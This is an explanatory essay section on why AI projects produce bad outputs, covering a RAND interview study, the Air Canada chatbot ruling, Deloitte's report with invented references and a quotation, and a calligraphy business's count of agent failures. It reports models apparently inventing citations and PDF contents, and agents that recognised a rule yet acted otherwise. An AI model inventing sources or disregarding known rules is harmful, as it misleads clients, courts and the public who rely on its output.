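RAND is a non-profit research organisation and does not sell AI software. For its report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of building AI systems. The researchers counted a project as a failure if the organisation running it saw it as one.

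The interviewees described five main causes: leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem, the data was inadequate, teams chased the newest technology, the organisation lacked the infrastructure to manage data and deploy models, or the problem was too hard for AI. They blamed leadership most often. In one example, a business wants the price that earns the most profit but asks for a model that finds the "best" price, and the engineers build one that maximises sales.

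This resembles the director's failure to specify the quarter, but the director can fix that by adding two words and asking again, while the engineers may have to build a different model.

Most of RAND's interviewees were engineers who did not manage anyone, and Ryseff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results toward blaming leaders. The interviews took place in 2023, before most companies used agents. RAND cites an estimate by others that more than 80% of AI projects fail, though people often credit the figure to RAND itself.

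### Air Canada's refund advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked on Air Canada's website for a flight. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket, even if he had already travelled. He bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

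In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

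The decision establishes that the advice contradicted the policy, but not why. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the record doesn't show whether the chatbot used a language model. The cause could have been a data error (such as a fixed reply based on an old policy), a retrieval error or a model error. People who cite the case as AI hallucination are assuming that a model misread the policy or invented the rule.

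The airline could have caught the mistake without knowing its cause by asking the chatbot whether a passenger can claim the fare after travelling, then comparing the reply with the linked page. Automatically comparing each reply with the page it links to might also have worked. The airline would need to repeat either check whenever the policy or the chatbot changed.

### Deloitte's false references

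Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

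The department published a corrected version that October. It included a disclosure that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. The reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. The department confirmed that some footnotes and references had been wrong but said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte did not publicly state that the model had produced the false references, though this is the most likely explanation. A simple retrieval error is unlikely, because a search of a genuine library catalogue can't return a book that nobody wrote. The public record doesn't include the prompts or the trace, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had real sources and didn't use them, or whether somebody asked it for references without supplying any. The model should not have invented references in either case, but in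 the second Deloitte could also have prevented the problem by supplying the sources.

It is clearer why the errors reached publication. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught them. Looking up all 141 references would have taken about seven hours at three minutes each. The reviewer would also have had to open the real sources to check that they supported the sentences citing them.

### One business that counted its own failures

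Company logs could show the causes of bad outputs, which surveys and legal records lack, but few companies publish those causes. Reports of incidents at AI services often concern outages. Outages should be counted separately from bad outputs, because during an outage the director receives an error message or nothing, rather than a plausible wrong number.

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) provides a rare count of bad content from live use, at a two-person Japanese calligraphy business. The business uses about a dozen AI agents for work such as maintaining its website and handling customer relations. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and loaded the company's written rules and notes at the start of each session. Other AI agents later read about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 and found roughly 1,900 failures that a person or an automatic check had caught.

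The business first searched conversations that contained words typical of corrections, then checked all the others to see whether this filter had distorted the result.

| Where the failure lay | Filtered conversations (795 failures) | Remaining conversations (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| The needed rule or fact was not loaded | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| The rule was loaded without the explanation of when it applies | 7.3% | 5.4% |
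| The agent had everything but didn't recognise that the rule applied | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| The agent recognised the rule and did something else | 12.1% | 12.7% |

So in about 91% of cases, the agent had the relevant knowledge and still failed. That looks like the opposite of Latch's result, and most of these cases would count as model errors under the earlier definitions. But the business had spent months writing a new rule after almost every mistake, which left few rules unwritten. A company that has written down very little could have a quite different mix of causes. The count also excludes failures that nobody caught, and a wrong answer caused by an unwritten rule is particularly hard to catch.

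The labels are also weak. When the business checked them, the quoted evidence fully supported only 44% of them. A second count supported only the broad conclusion that more knowledge would not have fixed most failures, and agreement was moderate (kappa 0.59). Some of the "loaded" cases may be data errors. In one, a corrected fact appeared in three places, but the agent followed an outdated note that was still loaded.

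The business also ran a form of replacement test, replaying real failures 192 times in total, using three models of different strength, with and without the relevant rule. The strongest model failed in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If the replays were divided equally among the six combinations, each had 32, so the strongest model failed about three times without the rule and once with it, which is far too few failures to measure the effect of a missing rule.

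The tool that the agents in the logs used to read web pages sometimes invented the contents of PDF files, and a written warning about this failed three times. The problem stopped after the business blocked the tool from opening PDFs, a fix that did not depend on the agents recognising anything.
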